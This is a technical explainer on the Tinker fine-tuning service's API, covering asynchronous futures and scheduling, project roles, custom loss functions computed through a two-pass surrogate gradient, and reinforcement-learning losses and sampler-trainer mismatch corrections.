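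Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 101* shows an example of what `sample` returns. The prompt was "The three largest cities in the world by population are", and the model continued with "Tokyo, Delhi, and Shanghai". Tokyo had a logprob of −0.22, or a probability of 80 percent. The comma after Shanghai had a logprob of −2.13, or 12 percent. The reply stopped mid-sentence because it reached the client's 50-token limit, which the server reported as the reason.

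### Futures

Each call immediately returns a future, an object that stands for a result that does not exist yet, so the program can do other work and collect the result later. A call over a network to a busy GPU can take seconds or minutes, and if the program had to wait each time, both it and the server would spend much of that time idle.

A program can submit `forward_backward` and then `optim_step` without waiting in between. The update will still use the new gradients because the server executes a training client's requests in the order the program submitted them.

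The library used to make this ordering guarantee more visible. Thinking Machines Lab's *Async and Futures* describes a scheme in which a program running several tasks at once had to wait twice for each call, first for confirmation that the server had the request in its proper place in the queue, and then for the result. In the current version, documented in the lab's *Async Patterns*, the call itself submits the request and the program waits only once.

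### Clock cycles

Submitting calls early matters more with Tinker than with a researcher's own GPU because of how the server schedules work. Thinking Machines Lab's *Under the Hood* explains that the server assigns each run to a pool of machines that handles many users' adapters. The pool works in lock-step rounds called clock cycles. In each cycle, it runs a forward-backward operation and an optimizer step for every adapter with work waiting. A request that arrives just after a cycle starts has to wait for the next one.

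Suppose a program sends `forward_backward`, waits for the result and then sends `optim_step`. The first request runs in cycle 1. Its result reaches the client shortly after cycle 2 has begun, so the second request has to wait for cycle 3, and the update takes three cycles. If the program sends both requests together, they can run in the same cycle.

The program usually receives its results after the next cycle has started, so it still misses a cycle between updates. It can avoid this by pipelining, which means submitting batch 2 before collecting the results of batch 1. Training then uses one cycle per update instead of two. The mathematics stays the same, because the server applies the first update before it computes the second batch's gradients.

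According to the earlier documentation, a cycle took about 10 seconds. At that speed, one pass through 6,000 examples at a batch size of 4, or 1,500 updates, would take the following times.

| How the program submits its calls | Cycles per update | Time for 1,500 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Waits after every call | 3 | 12 hours 30 minutes |
| Sends both calls together, then waits | 2 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
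| Also sends the next batch early | 1 | 4 hours 10 minutes |

Cycles can evidently be much shorter now. The small model in Tutorial 102 completed whole steps in about 2 seconds, even though the tutorial's loop does not send the next batch early. The ratios between the three rows should still hold roughly on a busy pool. On an idle pool, a cycle may start as soon as `forward_backward` arrives, before `optim_step` does. Thinking Machines Lab pointed out in an earlier version of the page that the update then uses a second cycle but takes no longer.

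Users can check for missed cycles. A demonstration script from Thinking Machines Lab reads a cycle number from the metrics of each `forward_backward` call. If the number rises by two between updates, the program has missed a cycle.

Pipelining doesn't work for a program that uses each batch's loss to choose the next batch, so such a program takes about twice as long. Small batches are also no faster than large ones, since every adapter in the pool waits for the same cycle to finish. But sharing the pool keeps it busy even when each user sends only a little work, and users pay only for the computation they use.

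The company advises programmers not to cancel slow requests and resend them. The library already retries after temporary failures, and a sampling request that normally takes a minute can take much longer when many people are using the service. A program that cancels every slow request makes no progress, and its repeated requests slow the service down for everyone else.

### From launch to November 2026

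Thinking Machines released version 0.1.0 of the library on 1 October 2025, the day it launched Tinker. Access was limited at first, although groups at Princeton, Stanford, Berkeley and Redwood Research had already completed projects with the service, according to eWeek's *Mira Murati's AI Lab Releases Its First Product Called Tinker*. The largest model was the mixture-of-experts Qwen-235B-A22B. The central calls were much the same as today's, but the models accepted only text.

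Thinking Machines named no laboratory when it claimed, in its one-year review, that frontier laboratories use the same API internally.

On 12 December 2025 Thinking Machines opened Tinker to everyone, without a waiting list. It also added Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, and two Qwen models that accept images. To give the Qwen models an image, the client places the image's bytes between tokens in the input. The rest of the loop is unchanged.

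To test image input, the company fine-tuned the larger Qwen model to name the object in a photograph, using four standard datasets of cars, flowers, pets and general objects. It compared the model with DINOv2, a vision model to which it had added a layer for choosing among the categories. Qwen did better when there were few labelled examples per category, and was reasonably accurate with just one. The company acknowledges that the comparison favours Qwen in one respect, because a language model has already learned what a word like "sunflower" means, while DINOv2 has to learn each category from the examples.

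Tinker added audio input in July 2026 with the company's own model, Inkling. More recently, it added Kimi K3.1 Pro, now the largest model on the service.

At first, `optim_step` offered only Adam. By version 0.38.0, released on 5 November 2026, users could also choose Dimuon, an optimizer that Thinking Machines designed for LoRA. In the company's tests, Dimuon reached a lower loss than AdamW in fewer steps of supervised training and did about as well as AdamW in reinforcement learning. Dimuon needs a learning rate 10 to 100 times as large as AdamW's.

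The user chooses the optimizer when creating the training client and cannot change it during the run, presumably because each optimizer stores different information about past gradients. The user can save a checkpoint and start a new run from it with the other optimizer, but that optimizer starts with no record of past gradients.

The options for logprobs have grown the most. In the earlier API reference, a client could get the logprob of each token in a prompt, the most likely alternatives at each position, and the logprobs of the tokens that the model generated. Thinking Machines Lab's *SamplingClient* reference for version 0.39.0 adds four options:

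- The client can name particular tokens and get their logprobs at chosen positions. A researcher can compare "yes" with "no" at the end of a question, for example, even if neither is among the model's favourites.
- It can get the most likely alternatives at each position in the generated text as well as in the prompt.
- It can have the server draw random alternatives from the model's own distribution at every position in a prompt, each with its logprob.
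- It can score only the last part of a prompt. The server can then reuse its earlier work on the beginning, which makes it cheap to compare many possible endings of one long document.

For the first and third of these, the server caps the prompt length multiplied by the number of tokens requested. The reference describes this as a bound on cost. The cap also limits how many numbers a single request can extract from the model, which matters little when anyone can download the base model but would matter if the model were secret.

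Users have always been able to download their trained adapters. The library can now also export trained weights in formats that other software uses, such as the format used by the model-sharing site Hugging Face. By version 0.38.0, users could have the server encrypt an export for up to ten recipients, so that only someone with a matching private key can open the files.

The library went through about 80 releases in its first 14 months. A researcher can record which version an experiment used, but the software on the server can still change. Thinking Machines says it installs server updates without pausing training runs, so a long run may begin on one version of the server's software and end on another. The company also says it has moved the whole service to newer GPUs twice. Although Tinker exposes far more of the training recipe than OpenAI's service did, repeating an old run exactly still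 depends on Thinking Machines.

### Roles and permissions

Tinker's first users were mostly individual researchers. As companies began to use it, Thinking Machines added administrative controls, including single sign-on (one company login for many services), private network connections, and an audit log that a customer's software can read.

An organisation on Tinker divides its work into projects. Each session belongs to one project, as do the runs and checkpoints it produces. People get access to a whole project, not to single checkpoints, and each person has one of three roles in it.

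| Role | Sample from saved models | Start runs, read training checkpoints | Delete data, manage members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Project Member | Yes | Yes | No |
| Project Sampler | Yes | No | No |

The Sampler role suits an application that only needs replies from a finished model. Its holder cannot see the training runs or start more training from the model.

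While a session is live, only the person who created it can run training steps, sample or save weights in it. This applies even to the organisation's administrator. The company set this rule to stop colleagues from accidentally disrupting each other's jobs, but it also ties each live operation to one account.

If a program does not name a project, its session goes into the organisation's default project, where every member can read and write the results unless an administrator has changed the settings. An administrator can prevent this by making the default project read-only. The server then rejects any session that does not name a project.

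## How can a custom loss run on a model the researcher cannot touch?

Tinker's `forward_backward` call takes the name of a built-in loss. In November 2026 the choices were cross-entropy for supervised training and six losses for reinforcement learning, according to Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions*. Researchers often want a different loss. On their own GPUs they would write it in a few lines of Python, and a library such as PyTorch would compute the derivatives through the loss and the model together. Tinker splits that computation, running the loss formula on the client and the model on the server.

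Tinker's `forward_backward_custom` keeps the loss formula on the client, so the provider doesn't have to run strangers' code beside its models, which it has good reason to avoid. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* explains that the client computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the logprobs, the server backpropagates it through the model, and the resulting gradient is exact.

### Two passes

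A call to `forward_backward_custom` has three steps:

1. The client sends the batch. The server runs a forward pass and returns the logprob of every target token.
2. The client computes the loss from those logprobs, and PyTorch works out how much the loss would change if each logprob changed slightly.
3. The client sends the batch again, with those derivatives (signs flipped) as token weights. The server runs an ordinary forward and backward pass.

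To see why this works, number the target tokens in the batch from 1 to M and write ℓᵢ for the logprob of token i. Each ℓᵢ depends on the adapter's parameters, θ. The loss can be any differentiable function of the logprobs, L = f(ℓ₁, …, ℓ_M). Write gᵢ for the derivative ∂L/∂ℓᵢ. By the chain rule,

∂L/∂θ = Σᵢ gᵢ ∂ℓᵢ/∂θ

The client can compute every gᵢ, because that takes only the formula and the logprobs. Computing ∂ℓᵢ/∂θ takes the model's weights, so the server has to do it. Now treat the gᵢ as fixed numbers and define a much simpler loss, called the surrogate:

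S = Σᵢ gᵢ ℓᵢ

Its derivative is also Σᵢ gᵢ ∂ℓᵢ/∂θ. A backward pass on S therefore gives the gradient of L, however complicated f is.

The server needs no new code for this. Thinking Machines' *Cross-Entropy* gives the built-in supervised loss as −Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ, where the client supplies the weights wᵢ. Setting wᵢ = −gᵢ turns this loss into S, and a negative weight makes a token less likely. North-Shore-AI's *Tinkex.Training.CustomLoss*, which documents a community version of the library for the Elixir programming language, includes the same minus sign.

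The two gradients are equal only at the parameters where the client computed g, so the adapter must not change between the passes. Tinker ensures this by running a training client's requests in order. A program can submit the optimizer step before the loss function has run. If the function then crashes, the library rejects all the requests queued behind it, according to Thinking Machines Lab. This prevents the optimizer from applying an update with part of the gradient missing.

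The server must also sum the weighted logprobs without rescaling them. Baseten's *Loss functions* describes a similar service from an AI cloud company. Users can choose to average a built-in loss over positions, but the call for custom losses always uses the sum.

The same trick is useful on a single machine. Sentence Transformers, a library for training models that turn text into vectors, uses it to save memory when a loss compares every example in a large batch with every other. It computes the vectors in small groups without storing what a backward pass would need, computes the loss once for the whole batch, and saves the derivative of the loss with respect to each vector. Then it runs the groups again with gradients. The chain rule allows the computation to be split at the vectors, as it is here, or at the logprobs, as in Tinker.

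### A preference loss, with numbers

Direct preference optimization (DPO), one of the methods OpenAI's fine-tuning service offers, is a good test of a custom loss because its loss depends on two replies at once and is not a simple weighted sum. According to Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, the method needs no separate model to score replies, only logprobs from the model being trained and from a frozen reference model.

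The logprob of a whole reply is the sum of its tokens' logprobs. Suppose that partway through training the four logprobs are as follows.

| Reply | Model in training | Reference model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −12 | −13 | +1 |
| Rejected | −10 | −9.5 | −0.5 |

The margin m is the change for the preferred reply minus the change for the rejected one, so here it is 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5. In terms of m, the DPO loss is

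L = −log σ(βm)

where σ again turns any number into one between 0 and 1. In Lambert's lecture on DPO, the whole calculation takes four lines of code. With β at 0.1, the default in Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 403*, βm is 0.15, σ(0.15) is 0.537 and the loss is 0.621, down from 0.693 at the start of training.

The client now differentiates:

∂L/∂m = −β(1 − σ(βm)) = −0.1 × 0.463 ≈ −0.046

The margin rises one for one with the preferred reply's logprob and falls one for one with the rejected reply's. Each reply's logprob is the sum of its tokens' logprobs, so g is −0.046 for every preferred token and +0.046 for every rejected token. The client sends −g as the weight for each of these tokens, which is +0.046 for preferred tokens and −0.046 for rejected ones, and sends zero for each prompt token.

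The second request contains two sequences with small weights. It does not include β, the reference model or σ. The surrogate's value is 0.046 × 12 − 0.046 × 10 ≈ 0.09, far below the true loss of 0.621. The difference does not affect training, because the optimizer uses only the gradient, but a researcher who wants to plot the loss must use the value computed on the client.

The weights change during training, from 0.05 when the margin is zero to 0.027 at a margin of 10 and 0.005 at 30. A pair that the model has already learned to separate therefore hardly affects the next update. A supervised run with fixed weights of +0.05 and −0.05 would start with the same gradient, but it would keep lowering the probability of the rejected reply with the same weight.

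The example also shows that DPO works on probabilities relative to the reference model's. The model still gives the rejected reply about seven times (e²) the probability of the preferred one, compared with about 33 times (e³·⁵) under the reference model.

Once the client has collected the reference logprobs, they can stay on the researcher's computer. The loss function on the client can read every field of the training data, but the library sends the server only the input text, the target tokens and the weights. The researcher can therefore keep other fields, such as annotators' scores, private, although the weights reveal something about them.

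### What the second pass costs

Thinking Machines says the custom-loss call uses 1.5 times as many floating-point operations as a plain `forward_backward` and takes up to three times as much wall-clock time. Fireworks AI's *Loss Functions* gives the same figures for its own version of the call.

The factor of 1.5 comes from using LoRA. In full training, a backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, because it computes derivatives for both the activations and the weights. LoRA freezes the base weights, so it skips most of the weight derivatives. An ordinary step then takes about as much arithmetic as two forward passes, and the custom loss adds one more. If the server trained all the weights, an ordinary step would take as much as three forward passes, and the extra pass would add only a third.

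Thinking Machines attributes the longer wall-clock time to scheduling. Tinker's clock cycles would triple the time, because the logprobs reach the client too late for the second pass to run in the next cycle. Pipelining can't remove this delay, because the client needs the logprobs to compute the weights.

Network traffic is rarely a problem. For a batch of 128 sequences with 1,000 tokens each, the server sends 128,000 logprobs and the researcher's machine returns 128,000 weights, which is about half a megabyte each way at four bytes per number.

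A researcher can often avoid the second pass. If the loss is a weighted sum of logprobs and the weights are known in advance, the client can send those weights with the built-in cross-entropy loss. The custom call is necessary only when g depends on the current logprobs, as it does in DPO.

### The boundary of expressible losses

The two-pass method works for any loss that is a differentiable function of the logprobs the client requests. The loss can also use any numbers the client already has, but it can depend on the model only through those logprobs. This allows more losses than it might seem to, because the client chooses which logprobs to request.

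**Losses that compare sequences** are easy to support because the loss function receives the logprobs for the whole batch at once. Besides DPO, Thinking Machines mentions the Bradley–Terry loss, which models the probability that one reply beats another as the sigmoid of the difference between their scores. Its documentation also includes a loss equal to the variance of all the logprobs in a batch. Thinking Machines calls this loss practically useless, but it shows that the sequences can interact in any way.

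If the batch is too large for one request, a researcher can split it and run the two passes by hand. They call `forward` on each part, compute one loss from all the logprobs, send each part back with its weights under the cross-entropy loss, and then call `optim_step` once. The server adds up the gradients from the parts before that last call. Splitting the batch into several custom calls won't work, because each call computes a loss over only its own part.

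**Losses over a few candidate tokens** can also run this way. The client can name K target tokens at each position instead of one, and gets back a logprob for each token. Thinking Machines' example is a multiple-choice question about the capital of France, where only the letters A to D matter. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05, which total 0.5, the loss rescales them to add up to one. The right answer, B, then has a probability of 0.6, and the loss is −log 0.6 ≈ 0.51.

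The derivative with respect to each letter's logprob is its rescaled probability, minus one for the right answer. The client sends the negatives of these derivatives as weights, which are −0.2, +0.4, −0.1 and −0.1. The weights add up to zero, so no gradient reaches the logits of any token outside the four. Training moves probability among the letters without directly teaching the model to answer with a letter. Ordinary cross-entropy on B would teach the model both to answer with a letter and to choose B.

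**Distillation**, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities, is possible if it uses only some of the vocabulary. In one of Thinking Machines' examples, the teacher is a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model and the student has 30 billion parameters. The teacher generates a reply, and the client requests the teacher's 20 most likely tokens at each position. The client rescales their probabilities to add up to one and uses them to weight the student's logprobs in the loss. This loss is linear in those logprobs, so it takes a single pass. Divergences that weight each token by the student's own probability are nonlinear and need the custom call.

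Cutting off the list introduces an error. If a teacher assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2 to its two most likely tokens, a client that keeps only those two and rescales them to sum to 1 will train the student toward 0.71 and 0.29, with nothing for the rest. With 20 tokens the error is usually much smaller, and according to Thinking Machines' *tinker_cookbook.distillation.sdft.Config*, 20 matches the full vocabulary in practice. If the teacher's probability is spread more widely, the client can instead have the server draw random tokens from the teacher's distribution and weight them equally. The gradient is then noisier but correct on average.

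**Exact calculations over the whole vocabulary** are allowed in principle but usually require transferring too much data. Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B models 40x faster with TRL* estimates that an exact divergence for one 1,000-token sequence needs about 150 million logprobs with a Qwen model. At four bytes each, that is 600 MB, and the custom method would send the same number of weights back. Using only the top 20 tokens at each position would take 20,000 logprobs.

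Tinker's cap on logprob requests to a sampling model is another obstacle. Thinking Machines Lab counts the full prompt length towards the cap, so leaving out positions does not help. With the sparse format described in Thinking Machines' *tinker.types.TensorData*, which holds only the listed values, a client could ask for the whole vocabulary at a single position without sending empty cells for the others, but the full prompt would still count.

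Estimates are cheaper. A researcher might want to raise the model's entropy, H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v), to keep its replies varied. The gradient of the entropy is

∇H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v) ∇log p(v)

because the remaining term, Σᵥ p(v) ∇log p(v), is zero when the probabilities always add up to one. This is an average over tokens drawn from the model. The gradient of ½(log p(v))² is log p(v) ∇log p(v), so lowering half the squared logprob of freshly sampled tokens raises the entropy, on average. The first custom loss in Thinking Machines' documentation happens to be a sum of squared logprobs, included only to show how to write one.

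The interface cannot run **losses on hidden states**, such as a penalty on activations that point in the direction associated with misaligned answers. The server returns no activations and accepts no derivatives with respect to them, and the activations cannot be recovered from the logprobs. The chain rule does allow a split at this point, just as it allows Sentence Transformers to split the computation at the vectors. A provider could therefore offer the same two-pass method one layer further into the model if it were willing to send out activations.

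**Penalties on the weights** cannot be added through the interface either, except for weight decay. Some methods try to preserve old skills by penalising changes to the parameters those skills depend on most. A client could download the adapter and compute such a penalty, but it could not add the penalty's gradient to the one on the server. Weight decay is a setting in `optim_step`. It shrinks the adapter, which pulls the model back towards the base model. Researchers who want a different kind of restraint can penalise changes in the logprobs instead.

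**Second-order methods**, which use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, fail for a subtler reason. The second derivative of L is

∇²L = Σᵢ gᵢ ∇²ℓᵢ + Σᵢⱼ (∂²f/∂ℓᵢ∂ℓⱼ) ∇ℓᵢ ∇ℓⱼᵀ

The surrogate treats g as constant, so its second derivative includes only the first sum and would be wrong even if the server could differentiate twice. This also rules out exact gradients for training methods that differentiate through an earlier update, as some forms of meta-learning do.

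A loss can also be computed from the logprobs, as the interface requires, and still train nothing. Accuracy, for example, changes only when one answer overtakes another, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Fireworks AI warns that such a loss produces zero gradients. On Baseten, positions that the loss should ignore have a logprob of 0, the same value as a perfect prediction, so including them in an average makes the model seem better than it is.

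Policy-gradient losses, the usual choice for reinforcement learning on language models, work through a restricted interface because they need only the logprobs of sampled tokens and numbers that the client computes from the rewards.

### Running the researcher's loss on the server

Thinking Machines has since added a way to avoid the extra pass. With `create_custom_loss`, which it still labels alpha, a researcher writes the loss as a Python function. The library traces it with torch.fx, which runs the function once on stand-ins for the real inputs and records every operation. The library then checks the recording and uploads it if the server supports the feature. The server can then compute the loss between its own forward and backward passes, so a custom loss takes a single `forward_backward`, like a built-in one. A fixed list of tensor operations is also much easier to check than arbitrary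 Python.

Thinking Machines Lab sets these rules for traced losses.

| Rule | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The function runs on one datum at a time, and the total loss is the sum | Preference pairs, variance across a batch and any other comparison between sequences |
| Each input has the same number of dimensions in every datum | Mixing single-target and multi-target examples in one call |
| No Python branching on a tensor's value | Ordinary `if` statements, such as one that skips an example once its loss is low enough |
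| Only the `torch` and `math` libraries | Statistics packages, or a call to another model from inside the loss |
| No `torch.nn` modules | A small neural network inside the loss, such as one that learns how much each token should count |
| No tensors from outside the function | A shared table of values, such as one weight for each word in the vocabulary |
| Metrics are single numbers that combine across datums as a sum or a mean | Reporting a batch's median or a histogram |
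| A traced loss works only within the session that created it | Carrying it over to a new session without creating it again |

Researchers can work around some of these rules. Tracing fails on an `if` statement because the stand-ins have no values to test, but a researcher can often get the same effect with tensor arithmetic, for example by multiplying the unwanted terms by zero. A researcher can also send values from outside the function as extra inputs with each datum, though this passes them to the server, whereas the two-pass method keeps them on the client.

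The first rule is the serious limitation. It matches Tinker's built-in losses, for which each datum contains everything the loss needs. The multiple-choice loss, nonlinear distillation over a few top tokens, and the squared-logprob estimate of entropy all satisfy this rule. DPO does not, because its weight for each token depends on both replies. Putting both replies in one datum would not be equivalent, because the model would read the first reply before predicting the second.

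Even when it runs on the server, the traced function receives only logprobs and the client's own inputs, so it cannot access hidden states or weights. Where the server does not yet support traced losses, the library runs them on the client under the same restrictions, without the speed gain.

For a popular loss, the provider can instead write the code itself. Thinking Machines invites users to suggest custom losses for its built-in list, though that list had no preference loss in November 2026. Baseten has a built-in DPO loss, in beta, which requires preferred and rejected replies in alternating order and doesn't accept a batch with an odd number of replies. It takes one pass and lets researchers set β, but changing the formula requires the custom call.

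## How does reinforcement learning run over remote calls?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own replies, so the data has to come from the current model or a recent version of it. A remote run therefore alternates between a sampler, which generates text, and a trainer, which computes gradients. Both run on the provider's machines, and the researcher's program passes data between them.

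### Round the loop once

Suppose a researcher wants a model to solve arithmetic puzzles, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On Tinker, each round has six steps:

1. The client calls `save_weights_and_get_sampling_client`, which publishes the current adapter to a sampler.
2. The client sends a puzzle to `sample` and asks for four replies. The server returns each reply's tokens, with the logprob the sampler gave to each.
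3. The client scores the replies. It can run any code for this, including unit tests or a call to another company's model.
4. The client turns the rewards into advantages, which are positive for replies that should become more likely and negative for the others.
5. The client sends the tokens, the sampler's logprobs and the advantages to `forward_backward`.
6. The client calls `optim_step`, and the next round begins.

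Publishing is quick because only the adapter has changed. A service that trained all the weights would have to move much more data. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* cites a Fireworks AI figure of 1,024 GiB for a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per weight, whereas the rank-32 Llama adapter from earlier is 0.83 GB.

The usual way to compute advantages is to compare replies to the same prompt. Say the four replies get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5, so their advantages are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5, and every token in a reply gets that reply's advantage. GRPO, the method that introduced these group comparisons, also divides by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.5 here, so the advantages would become +1, −1, −1 and +1. Many recent runs leave out the division. If all four replies are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero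 and the model learns nothing from the group.

The datum is much like a supervised one, but has advantages in place of weights. Thinking Machines notes that an advantage of zero excludes a position from the loss, so the client sets the advantages to zero for prompt tokens.

### The objectives

The basic policy gradient multiplies the gradient of each token's logprob by the token's advantage. This is correct only if the replies come from the model in training. If they come from a slightly different model, the loss has to correct for tokens that the sampler picks too often or too rarely. Tinker's `importance_sampling` loss does this with a ratio:

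L = − Σₜ (pₜ / qₜ) Aₜ

Here pₜ is the probability the trainer gives token t, qₜ is the probability the sampler gave it, and Aₜ is the advantage. If qₜ is twice pₜ, the token gets half the weight. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this correction is incomplete, because it covers only the choice of each token and not the chance of reaching that point in the reply.

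Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, also limits how far one batch can move the model. With r for the ratio p/q, its loss is

L = − Σₜ min( rₜAₜ , clip(rₜ, 0.8, 1.2) Aₜ )

The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. These limits are Tinker's defaults, and users can change them.

A token from one of the right answers has an advantage of +0.5. The sampler gave it a probability of 0.40, and after a few updates the trainer gives it 0.54, so the ratio r is 1.35. The unclipped term is 1.35 × 0.5 = 0.675, and the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. PPO uses the smaller term, 0.6, which no longer depends on the weights. The gradient is therefore zero, and this batch cannot raise the token's probability any further.

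If the same token came from a wrong answer, the two terms would be −0.675 and −0.6. PPO would take the first term, which still depends on the weights, so training would bring the token's probability back down.

CISPO, another built-in loss, uses the clipped ratio only as a fixed multiplier on the logprob's gradient, so clipping at the top never sets a token's gradient to zero. Tinker clips the ratio to between 0 and 4 by default. The table gives the multiplier for three cases, where a positive number makes the token more likely.

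| Loss | r = 1.35, A = +0.5 | r = 1.35, A = −0.5 | r = 6, A = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `importance_sampling` | +0.675 | −0.675 | −3 |
| `ppo` | 0 | −0.675 | −3 |
| `cispo` | +0.675 | −0.675 | −2 |

In the last column, PPO's clip gives no protection against a very large ratio on a token from a bad reply.

All three losses add up the per-token values without averaging them, so long replies count for more. A researcher can offset this by shrinking the advantages of long replies before sending them. Tinker's policy-gradient and PPO losses also lack a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and Thinking Machines recommends putting one in the reward.

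### Same weights, different logprobs

Just after step 1, the sampler and the trainer hold identical weights, so every ratio should be exactly 1. In practice it rarely is, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format that cannot represent 2.5. In that format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 makes 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) makes 2, because each addition gives 2.5, which rounds down to 2.

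The sampler generates one token at a time, while the trainer processes the whole sequence at once, so the two can add the same numbers in different orders even when they use the same GPU code. Many systems use different code for each, and some also run the sampler at lower precision to make it faster.

In mixture-of-experts models, a rounding difference can also change which expert processes a token when two experts nearly tie, so that the sampler and the trainer run the token through different weights. One remedy is for the trainer to replay the sampler's routing decisions. The sampler in Together AI's *RL Training* exports these decisions along with its logprobs. Tinker's main reinforcement-learning losses accept only target tokens, logprobs and advantages, so a client can't pass routing decisions to the trainer. Thinking Machines would have to handle the replay on the server.

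The sampler and trainer assign nearly the same probability to most tokens. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found a small average difference in token probabilities but a maximum of up to 1.0, where one side was almost certain of a token that the other almost ruled out. *LongCat-Next* (2026), which describes a multimodal model, traced many training collapses to large differences on a few tokens in a sequence, or even one. Such a token could have a probability above 0.4 in the sampler and about 0.01 in the trainer, while the rest of the sequence differed by about 0.001. Excluding these tokens from training prevented the problem.

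Researchers can also create a mismatch by accident. If the sampler uses a cut-off to pick only from the most likely tokens, its distribution differs from the one the trainer assumes. Baseten tells users to pass the same cut-off to the trainer, and to sample at temperature 1 with no cut-off when they use a custom loss. Converting a reply to text and back can also change how it splits into tokens, so the client should keep the token IDs it received.

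### How a small mismatch biases training

At a position with two possible next tokens, A and B, the trainer might give each a probability of 0.5, while the sampler's errors make it pick A 60 percent of the time. If every reply earns an advantage of 1, neither token is better than the other, so there is nothing to learn.

Each sampled A pushes A's logit up by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and each sampled B pushes it down by 0.5. The average push is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.1, so training makes A more likely only because the sampler picks it 60% of the time instead of 50%. Weighting each sample by its importance ratio, 0.5/0.6 for A and 0.5/0.4 for B, corrects this exactly by making the average push 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

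Marek and Ryabinin call this push drift. Writing s for the gradient of a token's logprob, they split the average update at any point in a reply into two parts:

E[A s] = E[A] E[s] + Cov(A, s)

The averages are over the sampler's tokens. The covariance is the useful part because it links particular tokens to higher rewards. The first term is the drift, which pulls the trainer towards the sampler. This wouldn't matter much if the sampler stayed fixed, but the next round copies the trainer's new weights to the sampler and the same numerical error shifts them again, so the trainer's target keeps moving.

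Subtracting the group's mean reward reduces drift but doesn't remove it. The advantages average to zero across a group, but a half-written reply that is likely to reach the right answer still has a positive expected advantage.

### Remedies

Engineers can reduce the mismatch at its source, for example with GPU code that gives the same result for any batch size. With a remote service, only the provider can do this. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a post by Mantic, a forecasting company and early Tinker customer, reports that the sampler and trainer disagreed less on Tinker than in common open-source setups. The post gives no figures for this, and Thinking Machines published it on its own site.

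Anyone who has the logprobs can add a correction to the loss. The standard correction uses importance ratios, but a rare token can have an enormous ratio, which makes the gradient noisy. Li and Liu (2025) treat bias and variance as separate ways a mismatch can ruin a run. Capping the ratio reduces the variance but brings back some of the bias.

Marek and Ryabinin's alternative, score centering, subtracts the drift directly. The trainer replaces s with s − E[s], where E[s] is the average of s under the sampler's probabilities. Computing this average exactly requires the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary, but they found that the 128 most likely tokens were enough, and even 32 worked.

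The best correction depends on why the sampler is wrong. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model for 40 steps on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle about reaching a target number. They tried a sampler at lower precision, a stale sampler that kept its initial weights throughout, and one with both faults. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved. The untrained model solved 8.2 percent, and training with a matched, up-to-date sampler raised this to 46.5 percent.

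| Correction | Low-precision sampler | Stale sampler | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Importance sampling, ratio capped at 2 | 43.2 | 20.9 | 27.1 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 | 18.4 |
| Both corrections | 46.0 | 32.0 | 30.5 |

Low precision turned out to be nearly harmless with either correction. Staleness was much worse, and no correction fully repaired it. The smaller differences mean little, because the test had only 64 puzzles with eight attempts at each. (Importance sampling even did better with both faults than with staleness alone.)

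These tests are deliberately harsh and use a tiny model. When Marek and Ryabinin trained a 30-billion-parameter model with a mildly quantized sampler, uncorrected training stayed stable for 800 steps and matched the corrected runs. They report struggling to find natural setups bad enough to reveal differences between the best methods. So a researcher with a well-built service and a sampler with up-to-date weights may never need any correction beyond the importance ratio.

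Another option is to lower the learning rate during training. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch grows with gradient noise as training proceeds, and lowers the rate when replies suddenly get longer, which it treats as an early warning. A Tinker client can apply such a schedule without the provider's help. Li and colleagues, however, found that the numerical part of the mismatch stayed roughly constant, though they looked only at short runs that had not collapsed.

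Score centering is harder to run from the client because the client would have to receive and send back 128 logprobs per token. Tinker has a loss called `stable_reinforce`, in alpha, for runs where the sampler and trainer differ. The user turns on `record_stability_info` when creating the sampling client. The server then stores information about each sequence, and the client refers to it by a sequence number in the training call. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the stored data belongs to one session and expires after a period of inactivity.

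Thinking Machines Lab's client reference describes the stored data only as "stability information". Baseten uses the same setting name for its score-centering loss, where the sampler records the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens by default. Tinker's version may well work similarly. In Thinking Machines Lab's tests, the loss kept runs stable both with stale samplers and with purely numerical differences.

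### Idle GPUs and stale data

The simplest schedule is synchronous. The sampler finishes a whole batch, the trainer updates the adapter, and the sampler starts again with the new weights. Every reply then comes from the latest model, but the trainer has to wait for the slowest reply. verl's *Recipe* for asynchronous training describes how sampling GPUs sit idle while a few long replies finish.

A researcher can recover some of this time without using old data. As groups of replies finish, the client can send them to `forward_backward` while the rest are still in progress, then call `optim_step` after sending the last group. The update is the same as if the client had waited for all the groups to finish.

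Asynchronous training lets the sampler start the next batch before the update is ready. If sampling and training each take 100 seconds, a synchronous round takes 200 seconds and an asynchronous one takes 100, but the data comes from model weights that are one update old. verl, an open-source training library, lists an asynchronous run of this kind as 40 percent faster than the synchronous version.

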